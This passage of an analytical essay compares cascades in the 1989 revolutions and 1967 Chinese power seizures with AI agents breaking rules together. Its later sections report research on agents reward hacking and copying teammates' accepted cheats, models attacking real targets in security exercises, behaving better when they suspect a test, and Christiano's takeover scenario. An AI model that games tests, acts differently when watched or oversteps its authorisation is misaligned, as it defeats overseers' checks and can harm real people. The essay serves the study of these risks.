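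For 1989, we could rank the six countries by conditions a few years earlier, such as the strength of the organised opposition. Poland, which had Solidarity, went first, and Romania, which had almost no organised opposition, went last. This fits Beissinger's account. But confidence in Soviet protection was also falling during the year, so later oppositions faced weaker governments. We would need to know how much protection each government still expected at each date. Minutes of party leadership meetings might show this.

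### Officials who overthrew their superiors

A cascade can also spread within a government. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed disloyalty in his own party, and early in 1967 rebels overthrew local governments across China. Historians had long assumed that the rebels were mostly students and workers. Walder and Lu (2017), in *The Dynamics of Collapse in an Authoritarian Regime*, used published local histories to date these power seizures in 2,215 cities and counties, nearly every one outside Tibet.

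The students and workers were mostly in the cities, and in the average county less than 9 percent of the population was urban. By the end of February 1967, outside rebels had invaded government offices in only 8 percent of counties, yet power seizures had taken place in 69 percent. Investigation reports from Guangxi province indicate that local officials were themselves responsible. In one county, 520 of the 883 officials had joined rebel groups, more than 50 groups in all, by the end of November 1966.

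Many of these officials had defended their superiors only weeks before. They changed sides out of fear, since anyone who stood by a disgraced superior could be purged as an accomplice. When one government fell, officials at the next level down hurried to seize power before a rival did. Some county officials who saw a seizure at a higher office immediately telephoned their colleagues at home.

On 22 January 1967 radio stations across China broadcast a call for rebels to seize power, and by the end of the month they had done so in about half of all jurisdictions. The broadcast was a common shock that could have produced the surge without any imitation. But Walder and Lu also knew the chain of supervision, in which counties answered to prefectures and prefectures to provinces. The share of county seizures that came earlier than the one in the supervising prefecture fell from 47 percent before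 the broadcast to 18 percent afterwards.

Counties might have been slower to respond to the radio, so Walder and Lu tested whether a county's risk of seizure depended on when the office above it had fallen. They controlled for the county's province, how urban it was and its distance from that office. In one version of their model, the expected wait for a seizure was 35 days if the office above had fallen the day before, and 41 days if it had fallen a week before. Seizures in neighbouring counties hastened others before 22 January but not afterwards.

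For about a third of the jurisdictions, the local histories give only the month, and Walder and Lu usually filled in the average date for the same prefecture. These estimated dates could make the counties of a prefecture look more closely coordinated than they were. The fall from 47 to 18 percent comes only from cases with exact dates, so it avoids this problem.

The Chinese case doesn't fit either of the main explanations neatly. The officials reacted to one another, as in Kuran's theory, but most had no hidden wish to overthrow their superiors, so a secret survey in the summer of 1966 would not have revealed one. The state had not been visibly decaying either. Walder and Lu describe it as one of the most disciplined dictatorships in the world, and they think centralisation made it fall faster because every official was watching the level above. A structural theorist could answer that Mao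 had ordered the army and police not to interfere, which removed the government's main support just as Gorbachev removed East Germany's.

Researchers could run the same test on East Germany using the dates local party leaders resigned. If county leaders tended to resign soon after the leader of their own district, regardless of local protests, part of the cascade spread through the party. If they tended to resign soon after a large local demonstration, the crowds had more influence.

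### Whether uprisings cross borders

Many political scientists have found that a dictatorship with democratic neighbours is more likely to become a democracy. Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014) point out in *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* that most of these studies ignore when the neighbours became democratic. A neighbour's example can explain a wave only if the neighbour changed recently. Mexico became a democracy in 2000, and such a study would count its border with the United States as evidence of diffusion, although the United States had been democratic for about two centuries.

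In their own explanation, an economic crisis brings down a dictatorship, and the example of other countries then influences what replaces it. Neighbouring countries often have crises at the same time, so their dictatorships can collapse together without imitation. Among dictatorships with no neighbour in a growth crisis, 8 percent were in one themselves. The figure was 41 percent when some neighbours were in crisis and 68 percent when all were.

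They tested the theory on 125 dictatorships between 1875 and 2004. Recent democratisation in neighbouring countries did not make a dictatorship more likely to collapse, but poor economic growth did. After a collapse, however, a democracy was more likely to follow if neighbouring countries had recently democratised. The chance was about 50 percent if half of them had become democracies in the previous year, compared with about 25 percent on average.

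Political unrest can also cause an economic crisis, so Houle and colleagues used rainfall as a check. A drought can damage a farming economy, but protesters cannot cause a drought. Years of low rain were followed by more collapses, which supports the claim that economic crises contribute to them. The effect of growth is modest, though. A severe contraction was associated with a yearly risk of collapse of about 10 percent, compared with an average of 7.8 percent. Economic shocks may help explain why collapses cluster, but most dictatorships survive such shocks.

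The study is a poor guide to 1989 because it uses yearly data and tests for the effects of the previous year's events, so it could not detect any effect of the Leipzig marches in October on the Prague demonstrations in November. Houle and colleagues attribute the East European wave to a shared political shock, the end of the Soviet threat to intervene, and the published version, *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016), adds international political shocks to the theory. They also cite a study by Jay Ulfelder, who found that diffusion played a key part in starting only 7 of 43 recent episodes of liberalisation. Six of those seven were in countries formerly under Soviet influence, so 1989 may be an exception.

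Daily data better match the speed of a cascade. In *Why Democracy Protests Do Not Diffuse*, Brancati and Lucardi (2019) recorded the day democracy protests began worldwide from 1989 to 2011. Protests were not significantly more likely to start in a country after its neighbours had protests. Their summary of the work, *Is Political Protest Contagious?*, reports the same result with four sets of protest data, three definitions of a neighbour and five lengths of time. They argue that people protest over grievances at home, and that a neighbour's protest usually does little to change those grievances or the chance of success. Brancati (2017), in *Why Democracy Protests Are Not Common Today*, links democracy protests to economic crises and to close elections that the opposition lost.

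These checks make it unlikely that protests commonly spread to neighbouring countries, but they are weaker evidence about rare waves. Suppose one protest in twenty is dramatic enough to triple the chance of protest in a neighbouring country, and the other nineteen have no effect. The average protest then raises the chance by only 10 percent, which would be hard to detect because such protests are uncommon. Bunce and Wolchik (2019), in *Findings in Search of a Controversy and in Need of More Data*, object that no serious scholar had claimed this kind of diffusion was common. Brancati and Lucardi replied in *What we do not know about the diffusion of democracy protests* that they wanted to see how well diffusion explains such protests in general. Both sides can be right, because diffusion may have mattered in 1989 even if it rarely does.

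It may also be a mistake to look for copying only among neighbours. Goldring and Greitens (2019), in *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion*, found that dictatorships often break down along networks of similar regimes, which need not share a border. Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan are far apart, so a test based on borders would miss most of the copying that Beissinger documented. In 1989 the six countries were close together and had similar governments, so tests based on distance and on regime similarity would largely pick out the same countries.

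Hale (2019), in *How Should We Now Conceptualize Protest, Diffusion, and Regime Change?*, thinks domestic politics explains even 1989. He argues that leaders become vulnerable when they are unpopular and people expect them to be replaced soon. This is somewhat plausible for East Germany, where Honecker was 77 and had been seriously ill that summer. We could test the idea against imitation by checking whether East European countries with secure and fairly popular leaders stayed quiet while their neighbours rose, but by the end of 1989 none of the six had stayed quiet.

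### When the news stopped at a broken railway line

Researchers have found clearer signs of influence within countries, partly because they can find towns that lost contact with others by accident. In the winter of 1873, American women began marching on saloons to stop them selling alcohol. Yildirim, García-Jimeno and Iglesias Diaz report in *Women, Rails and Telegraphs* that this Temperance Crusade had reached more than 800 towns in 29 states by the following summer. Towns might have copied one another, or they might have acted separately because they had similar churches and similar problems with drunken husbands.

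García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim (2022), in *Information Networks and Collective Action*, used railway accidents to separate imitation from shared causes. A derailment could temporarily interrupt the link between two towns, making it harder for people in one to learn what people in the other were doing. The accident had nothing to do with how people in either town felt about alcohol.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 12 percent of towns protest within two weeks of a neighbouring town's protest if the line is open, and 7 percent do if an accident has closed it. The 5-point difference suggests that news or visitors from the neighbour mattered. But an accident might also discourage protest directly, perhaps by keeping people busy with late deliveries. We can check this with towns whose neighbours have not protested. If 4 percent of them protest whether the line is open or closed, accidents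 alone make no difference.

In terms of Manski's reflection problem, a railway accident changes whose behaviour a town can observe without changing its people or their grievances. García-Jimeno and colleagues found that protest spread between towns through rail and telegraph links, and that local newspapers carried much of the influence. Rail and telegraph together had more effect than their separate effects would suggest. An earlier version of the study, *Women, Rails and Telegraphs*, used railway strikes as well as accidents. Accidents are the better choice because strikers and temperance marchers might both have been reacting to the same hard times.

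The design has an advantage over the studies of West German television because a railway closure lasts for days, while poor reception in Dresden lasted for decades and may have changed what people wanted. Researchers could look for railway lines or telephone exchanges that failed in October 1989 and check whether the towns they served were slower to protest after a big march in Leipzig. The effect would probably be smaller than in 1874, because news could reach an East German town in many other ways.

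The channel that matters also varies between uprisings. In *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021) found that news of the Swing riots, a wave of unrest in England in 1830 and 1831, travelled through personal and trading contacts. They found no such role for transport or mass media. This resembles the East German evidence, in which broadcasts made no measurable difference and personal ties probably did.

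Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, used the rapid growth of microblogs to study protests and strikes between 2009 and 2017. They tested whether an event in one city became more likely to lead to an event in another as the two cities exchanged more posts. In 13.2 billion posts, they found a sizeable effect, despite censorship. Protests also spread from one cause to another, for instance from corruption to the environment. A shared grievance is a less likely explanation for this than for two protests about the same issue, although two cities could still have had the same unpopular officials.

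Protest may spread more readily within a country than between countries because people can learn more from a protest at home about how their own government might respond. A march in Leipzig that ended peacefully was good evidence of how police might behave in another East German city, whereas a peaceful march in Lisbon would have been almost no evidence. Prague in 1989 was an intermediate case, because the Czechoslovak government had its own police but, like East Germany's, depended on the Soviet army.

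### When expecting a crowd keeps people at home

None of these studies measured what people expected others to do, although thresholds depend on it. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), changed those expectations in an experiment. They asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest against the government and how many others they thought would go, and paid them for accurate guesses. The day before the protest, they told a randomly chosen group what the others actually planned, then asked everyone to guess again. After the protest, they compared attendance in that group with attendance among the rest.

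Students became less likely to go to the protest when they learned that more people were planning to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. Economists call actions *strategic complements* if each person is keener to act when others do, and *strategic substitutes* if each is less keen. The 2017 version of the study, *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, consistently found strategic substitutes.

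This is a problem for threshold models, which assume that a larger crowd never discourages anyone from joining. Suppose the share of people who turn out is 30 percent minus half the turnout they expect. Turnout then settles at 20 percent, and there is no tipping point. If a rumour makes everyone expect 30 percent, only 15 percent come. If people then expect each week's turnout to match the previous week's, 22.5 percent come the next week, about 19 percent the week after, and turnout soon returns to 20 percent.

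Whether company attracts or deters people probably depends on what it changes for them. Let r be the turnout a student expects. Her contribution is worth a when nobody else is there, and loses value at a rate s as the crowd grows. Her risk is d when she is alone, and falls at a rate k. Her net gain from going is

(a − sr) − (d − kr) = (a − d) + (k − s)r

If she expects more people to march, she becomes keener to go when k is larger than s, and readier to leave the work to others when s is larger. A student who joined a peaceful march in Hong Kong in those years ran little risk of being shot, so extra marchers made her only slightly safer, whereas in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 they could have made her much safer.

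The value of one person's contribution can also rise as others join. In an example from Lohmann's review, at least three of ten people must protest to bring down a government. If each of the other nine has a 10 percent chance of protesting, the tenth person has a 17 percent chance of deciding the outcome. That rises to 31 percent if the others each have a 22 percent chance of protesting, and falls to 7 percent if they each have a 50 percent chance. Good news about turnout can therefore encourage supporters of a movement that seemed too small to succeed, and make supporters of a large one complacent.

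The experiment is a limited test of cascades. It measured students' average response to news about one protest, and a minority might have responded the other way. The news was also about people in general, but many people may care more about whether their friends are going.

In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a protest. A year later, these students were more likely to attend another, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. This largely solves, for one movement, the problem that Greenwood and Yule met with factory accidents. Because the students were chosen at random, they were no more interested in protest than the others to begin with, so going once must have made them more likely to go again. The researchers also varied how many students they encouraged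 in each subject and year, to study the influence of classmates.

If Leipzigers responded in the same way, some people in each Monday's crowd came because they had come before, regardless of what others did. Repeat attendance could keep turnout high without people influencing each other, but it could not increase turnout without newcomers, so the steep rise in early October still needs another explanation.

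In Leipzig, too, expecting a large crowd may have started to discourage people from joining once marching became safe, because one more person would add little to a demonstration of 100,000. This is another possible reason why turnout fell after 6 November. Testing it would have required asking the same Leipzigers every week how many marchers they expected, and then recording who went.

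## What it would take to tell the two apart in warning signs of AI defection

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out long tasks with little human direction. Suppose 300 agents at 40 companies break their rules in a single week, some by faking test results and others by deleting records they were told to keep. Most of them may run on the same model and share a flaw. A software update may have reached all 40 companies on Monday and caused each agent to break its rules separately. Or a few agents may have broken the rules first, and the others did so after reading their work.

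*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring against AI failures, draws much the same distinction among the ways many systems could fail together: dependence on a single provider, a shared outside trigger, and interactions between agents. The cause matters because the remedies differ. If the agents share a flaw, replacing the model would fix it, but stopping them from reading one another's work would not.

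Much of the worry about AI systems defecting together goes back to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), although Christiano noted that none of its concerns were new. In one scenario, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence, and they behave well at first because that is how they gain it. People come to depend on automated systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed at once. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what happens after a catastrophe than from cooperating. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail. The disruption puts others in conditions unlike their training, and they fail too.

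This scenario resembles the combined explanation of 1989. Growing dependence is the structural change, the war or disaster is the trigger, and the chain of failures is the cascade. But the systems need not imitate one another, because each failure can cause the next by changing the conditions other systems work in. Christiano also thought there might be no medium-sized warnings if people were good at fixing small failures. If so, a long period without a serious incident would be weak evidence of safety, just as quiet streets were weak evidence of a regime's stability in Kuran's model.

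### Thresholds in a population of copies

An AI agent's threshold is the share of other agents that must already be breaking a rule before it does too. It can respond only to misconduct that appears in the text it receives. A structural change is anything that makes agents more likely to break rules regardless of what other agents do, such as a new model version, different instructions or harder tasks. A model has the equivalent of a hidden preference if it is disposed to break rules but does not show this when someone is checking.

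The comparison with 1989 fails in an important way, because thousands of agents may be copies of one model, while no two people in Leipzig were the same. The copies have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Their thresholds differ only because they have different tasks and instructions, and because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose 1,000 copies all have a threshold of 3 percent. If 29 of them break a rule, nothing more happens, but if 30 do, all the rest may follow at once. Misconduct would not rise gradually, so this cascade would look like a common shock.

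Copies of a model can also act alike without any contact. Anthropic, which develops Claude, investigated four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The agents' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic found no coordination between agents. The runs had the same weights, instructions and configuration error, which is enough to explain why they chose the same target.

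Researchers can rerun an AI system from the same situation, but nobody can rerun 9 October 1989 to find out how often the police in Leipzig would have withdrawn. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 significantly less likely to go ahead. Another model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour in the original incident may have been luck.

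### How often systems fail together without contact

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

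Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people. But the finding shows that models can fail alike without reading one another's work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that rival firms' agents may arrive at the same strategy without collaborating, because their models and training data are so similar.

Long before language models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. It also cites Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents using 23 models.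 Those programs also shared many failures.

A sudden burst of misconduct is therefore weak evidence of contagion. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule in any given week, so that ten do so on average. If the correlation between any two agents is ρ, the standard deviation of the weekly number is

√(1000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × [1 + 999ρ])

If the agents are independent (ρ = 0), this is about 3, and a week with 40 violations would almost never happen. If ρ is 0.1, it is about 32, and a week with 40 is unremarkable. In neither case has any agent influenced another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains the same contrast using illustrative models, not forecasts. Faults in separate models tend to average out across a large fleet of agents, while a fault in a shared model reaches all of them.

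### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Researchers can test whether agents influence one another by controlling what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to bypass the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, while a cheating agent made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

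Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, a third cheated in the first round, when there was no teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. The comparison agents were in teams, so the sentence was not the only difference, but they cheated at about the same rate as agents working alone, so being in a team probably mattered little. The shared instruction had greatly increased cheating without any imitation.

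In later rounds, agents could open a record of their teammates' previous submissions, with labels showing which ones the system had accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. This comparison probably overstates how much agents influenced their teammates, because the teams worked on 17 different problems, and a problem that tempted one agent to cheat may have tempted its teammates as well.

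Vaid then removed this difficulty by choosing what the record would show, so which agents saw a cheat no longer depended on the agents' earlier behaviour.

| Comparison | Cheated without it | Cheated with it | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about acceptance, no teammate's work in view | 6% | 44% | Mostly shared conditions |
| Accepted cheat in a live team's record | 4% | 94% | Influence mixed with differences between problems |
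| One accepted cheat in a prepared record, gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | Influence |
| The same, gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | Influence |
| The same, gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | Influence |
| Cheating neighbour in a network | 2% | 44% | Influence mixed with shared conditions |

With three accepted cheats in the record, the three models' cheating rates rose to 100, 94 and 68 percent. For gpt-4.1, the figures give a rough threshold distribution: 9 percent of runs cheated without an example, another 77 percent needed one, 8 percent needed two or three, and 6 percent did not cheat even with three. No one has measurements like these for Leipzig. But the gpt-4.1 figures describe runs rather than fixed types of agent, since the same model may cheat in one run and not in the next.

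One example of cheating is usually enough to lead gpt-4.1 to cheat, so larger teams are at greater risk. If each agent independently has a 9 percent chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one does is 31 percent in a team of 4 and 78 percent in a team of 16.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, but its results differ greatly from the other models'. Whether an example starts a cascade therefore depends heavily on which model the agents use.

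### What agents learned from one another

A teammate's cheat can show an agent both that cheating is acceptable and how to do it. Vaid found evidence of both effects. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Single agents cheated more often after seeing a working cheat with no author or label (12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 of 60).

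"Threshold" is slightly misleading here, because an agent may need only one working example of a cheat, however many teammates are cheating. To separate the effect of knowing that teammates cheat from the effect of learning how, researchers could show every agent the same cheat and vary only how many teammates had reportedly used it.

The effect also depended on what remained in the agent's conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Erasing the conversation therefore removed most of the influence, but researchers cannot erase people's memories of a demonstration they attended.

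### How a network can imitate contagion

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous submissions of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted them. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

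This difference alone would not prove influence. Suppose half of the agents work on a problem where 40 percent cheat whatever their neighbours do, and the other half work on a problem where nobody cheats. On the first problem, an agent with six neighbours has a 95 percent chance that at least one of them cheats (1 − 0.6⁶). Across both problems, 40 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat, compared with about 2 percent of those without one. These rates are almost exactly what Vaid found, even though no agent in this example has influenced another.

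The example is plausible because Vaid's networks worked on two problems, and on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Other evidence makes influence a more convincing explanation. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, although the problem had not changed. In a separate experiment with large teams and an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated.

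The first 11 percent still needs another explanation. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 agents in the network that Vaid had not planted, so most of the early cheaters could not have seen it cheat. They may have been reacting to honest neighbours' failures, since Vaid found elsewhere that seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. A shared condition probably produced much of the first wave, and imitation then helped it grow.

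### Why copying a cheat is not hidden defection

Unlike the discontented citizens in Kuran's theory, Vaid's agents may have had no hidden preference for breaking the rule. Many wrote that they copied earlier work because it had been accepted, which suggests that they treated the label as permission. Models' explanations can leave out the real causes of their behavior, so the experiments with labels are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. For gpt-4.1, a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 percent.

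Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), that activity averaged 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak support.

Fear of punishment does not seem to have been the main restraint, because 68 percent of agents copied the cheat even after reading that an audit had penalised it. They also submitted the cheating code openly. They were more like the Chinese officials who overthrew their superiors in 1967 than like discontented East Germans waiting for others to protest first.

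An experiment on hidden defection would have to keep the rules and permissions the same while varying whether agents had reason to expect a check. If agents broke the rule mainly when they expected no check, that would suggest a disposition that checking normally suppresses. Researchers could then vary how many other agents were breaking the rule, to see whether rule-breaking by others had the same effect as expecting no check.

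### Other evidence of contagion between agents

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained some agents in ways that led them to cheat, then showed those agents' work to agents built on 14 other models. After ten examples from one of the trained agents, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85 percent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent. But with examples from the same agent, GPT-5.5 cheated in about 25 percent of cases when its first attempt failed and it could try again.

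In another experiment, the source agents wrote plans for other agents to carry out. When an agent that had not learned to cheat wrote the plans instead, cheating fell to almost nothing. The agents carrying out the plans would therefore rarely have cheated on those tasks without the source agents' plans, and the Leipzig record has no such comparison.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating will spread. Suppose each agent sees k accepted submissions, and a small share x of all accepted submissions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is about kx. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ, about kxθ of the new submissions will be cheats. If agents without a cheat in view solve the task honestly with probability u, the share of cheats among newly accepted submissions will be about kxθ/u. Cheating therefore grows from a low level if

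R = kθ/u

is greater than 1, and declines if R is less than 1. With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, R is 0.63 on tasks that agents solve 80 percent of the time, and 1.25 on tasks that they solve 40 percent of the time. The agents are equally willing to copy in both cases, but harder tasks leave fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. This is the combined explanation in miniature, with a structural condition determining whether a cascade can grow. However, the formula assumes that no agent cheats without an example, so it cannot show how much cheating comes from a shared flaw.

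Ideas can also spread between agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one of six agents was instructed to promote an idea, such as the welfare of whales or the dominance of AI over humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, although Gemini 3 Flash took up AI dominance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. A brief warning in agents' instructions made them almost immune. Warnings also reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 82 percent then cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

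De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closest to measuring a model's own inclinations and its response to others separately. They repeatedly told agents which of two opinions every other agent held and asked them to choose. The chance of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

P = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning. If β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time. If 95 percent of the others hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 4 percent of the time. A group of such agents can therefore remain stuck on an opinion that its members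 lean against.

Because the researchers know exactly what each agent read, they largely avoid Manski's reflection problem. They applied the method to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and found tipping points and hysteresis like those in the threshold models. In one example, 35 agents with a fixed opinion changed the majority among 50 others, and the change lasted after the 35 had gone. But stating an opinion is much less serious than breaking a rule, and a model may conform when doing one but not the other.

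### When a model suspects a test

Fear could have distorted the surveys of East German youth, and experiments on an AI model can be distorted in a similar way if the model suspects it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure does not show that the model believed it was being evaluated or behaved differently as a result.

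Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent, compared with a fall from 57 to 53 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment used a single artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

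Suppose a model breaks a rule in 34 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 7 percent when it does. If it suspects a test half the time, researchers will record a rate of 20.5 percent. If a later version suspects a test 96 percent of the time, they will record about 8 percent. The model will seem much more obedient, although its behaviour outside tests has not changed.

Developers could correct for this if they knew how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company said little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Using Chinese models would not avoid the problem either, since Chow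 (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that their awareness of evaluation rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

Comparing agents that have and have not seen misconduct solves the problem only if both groups are equally likely to suspect that the situation is staged. A prepared record full of cheating might look artificial and raise that suspicion, in which case the experiment would understate how much agents influence one another at work. Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. The agents may have been suspicious, or the experimenters' code may have been less useful to copy.

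More realistic tests help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, in which models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than they did in an earlier testing tool. Researchers can also reconstruct real incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs one in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people during an AISI exercise. In simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were not real, but it also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Tests of other companies' models gave similar results. A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor reason to ignore what it does there.

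### The experiment that the 300 agents would need

After the week of violations at the 40 companies, investigators could start fresh copies of the same models and give them the same tasks. Some copies would have Monday's update and others would not. Within each group, the investigators would choose at random which copies saw other agents' misconduct. Suppose these are the shares that break the rules:

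| | No misconduct in view | Other agents' misconduct in view |
|---|---|---|
| Without the update | 1% | 2% |
| With the update | 10% | 60% |

The update alone raises the rate of rule-breaking by 9 percentage points, and seeing misconduct alone raises it by 1. If the two effects simply added up, 11 percent of agents with both would break the rules, but 60 percent do. So 49 of the 59 points above the starting rate appear only when both causes are present and, as in the earlier example of structure and incident, can't be attributed to either cause alone. The companies can still choose a remedy, because removing the update would cut the rate from 60 to 2 percent, and hiding the misconduct would cut it to 10.

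With 200 runs in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 49-point interaction would be about 8 points either way. Many companies could afford 800 short runs. The size of the interaction also depends on how we expect the causes to combine. The update multiplies the starting rate by ten and seeing misconduct doubles it, so someone might multiply the two effects and expect 20 percent with both, which would leave 40 points unexplained.

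The table does not show how far misconduct would spread among working agents, because that depends on how many others each agent sees. Suppose every agent has the update and sees the latest work of k randomly chosen colleagues. If a share r are breaking the rules, the chance of seeing at least one violation is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, and misconduct settles where

r = 0.10 + 0.50[1 − (1 − r)ᵏ]

Misconduct settles at 20 percent when each agent can see one colleague and at almost 60 percent when it can see six. Companies therefore need to log what each agent read and when, as well as what it did. If imitation explains the surge, violations should come after agents see misconduct, and the rate among updated agents that saw none should stay near 10 percent. If the update alone explains the surge, even isolated agents should begin breaking the rules soon after the update.

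The logs must also cover indirect contact. Agents trading in a market may never read one another's messages, but each trade changes the prices that all of them see. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that when such agents make correlated errors, changes to the shared market can allow those errors to build up over time. A company that logged only conversations would miss this influence. An accidental outage that cut some agents off from a shared file would help tell the two explanations apart, much as broken railway lines helped researchers study the Temperance Crusade.

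Investigators would need results for each model version, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 behaved very differently in Hu and colleagues' test. They would also need results from several model families. But if only one family's agents broke the rules, that would not prove a shared flaw, because that family might be the one most easily influenced. They would still have to compare agents that had seen the misconduct with agents on the same model that had not.

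Christiano's scenario is harder to test because its influence-seeking systems change their behaviour only when society could no longer recover from their failure. Companies can't safely create that situation, and a capable model might recognise a simulation of it. Good results from today's isolated runs would therefore be limited evidence about how the same models would behave in the real situation.

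### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

Published lists of AI incidents usually leave out how many similar runs ended without one, which is also the weakness of a history that covers only the governments that fell. Suppose a list contains 20 incidents, and in 15 of them the agents could read one another's work. If 900,000 runs allowed this contact and 100,000 did not, there were 1.7 incidents per 100,000 runs with contact and 5 per 100,000 without it. Incidents were less frequent with contact, but the list alone would make contact look dangerous.

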